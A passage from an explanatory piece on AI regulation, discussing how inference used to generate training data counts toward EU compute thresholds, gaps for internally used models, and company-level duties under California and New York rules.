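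Ord and Ruiloba Portilla nearly reverse their positions on the second route. Ord's revised paper treats the lack of any known success with language models as a reason for doubt. Ruiloba Portilla considers this route the more serious threat, because inference is getting cheap enough to generate training data on a huge scale. The cost of running one standard set of tests fell by a median factor of 73 a year, though other ways of averaging give factors from 27 to 32,000. Cheap inference makes the process affordable, but it isn't evidence that any lab has made it work.

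A large serving fleet could supply the inference for either route. In the EU, this inference counts towards the threshold if it generates private training data, but not if it answers users, even though the chips may do identical calculations. The second route would therefore count towards the EU threshold, as Ord agrees. But Ord sees a gap in the Act because its duties begin only when a developer places a model on the European market.

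Some rules cover a company's internal use of its models. The European Commission's FAQ treats some internal use as placing a model on the market, for example when a company depends on the model to provide a service to others. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also warns companies not to assume that unreleased models are exempt. In California, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months.

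Ord suggests regulators could also apply some rules to whole companies instead of individual models. California and New York already do this in part, because their strictest duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Fungibility would least affect a duty based only on company size, since the duty would apply however the company divided its machines between training and serving.
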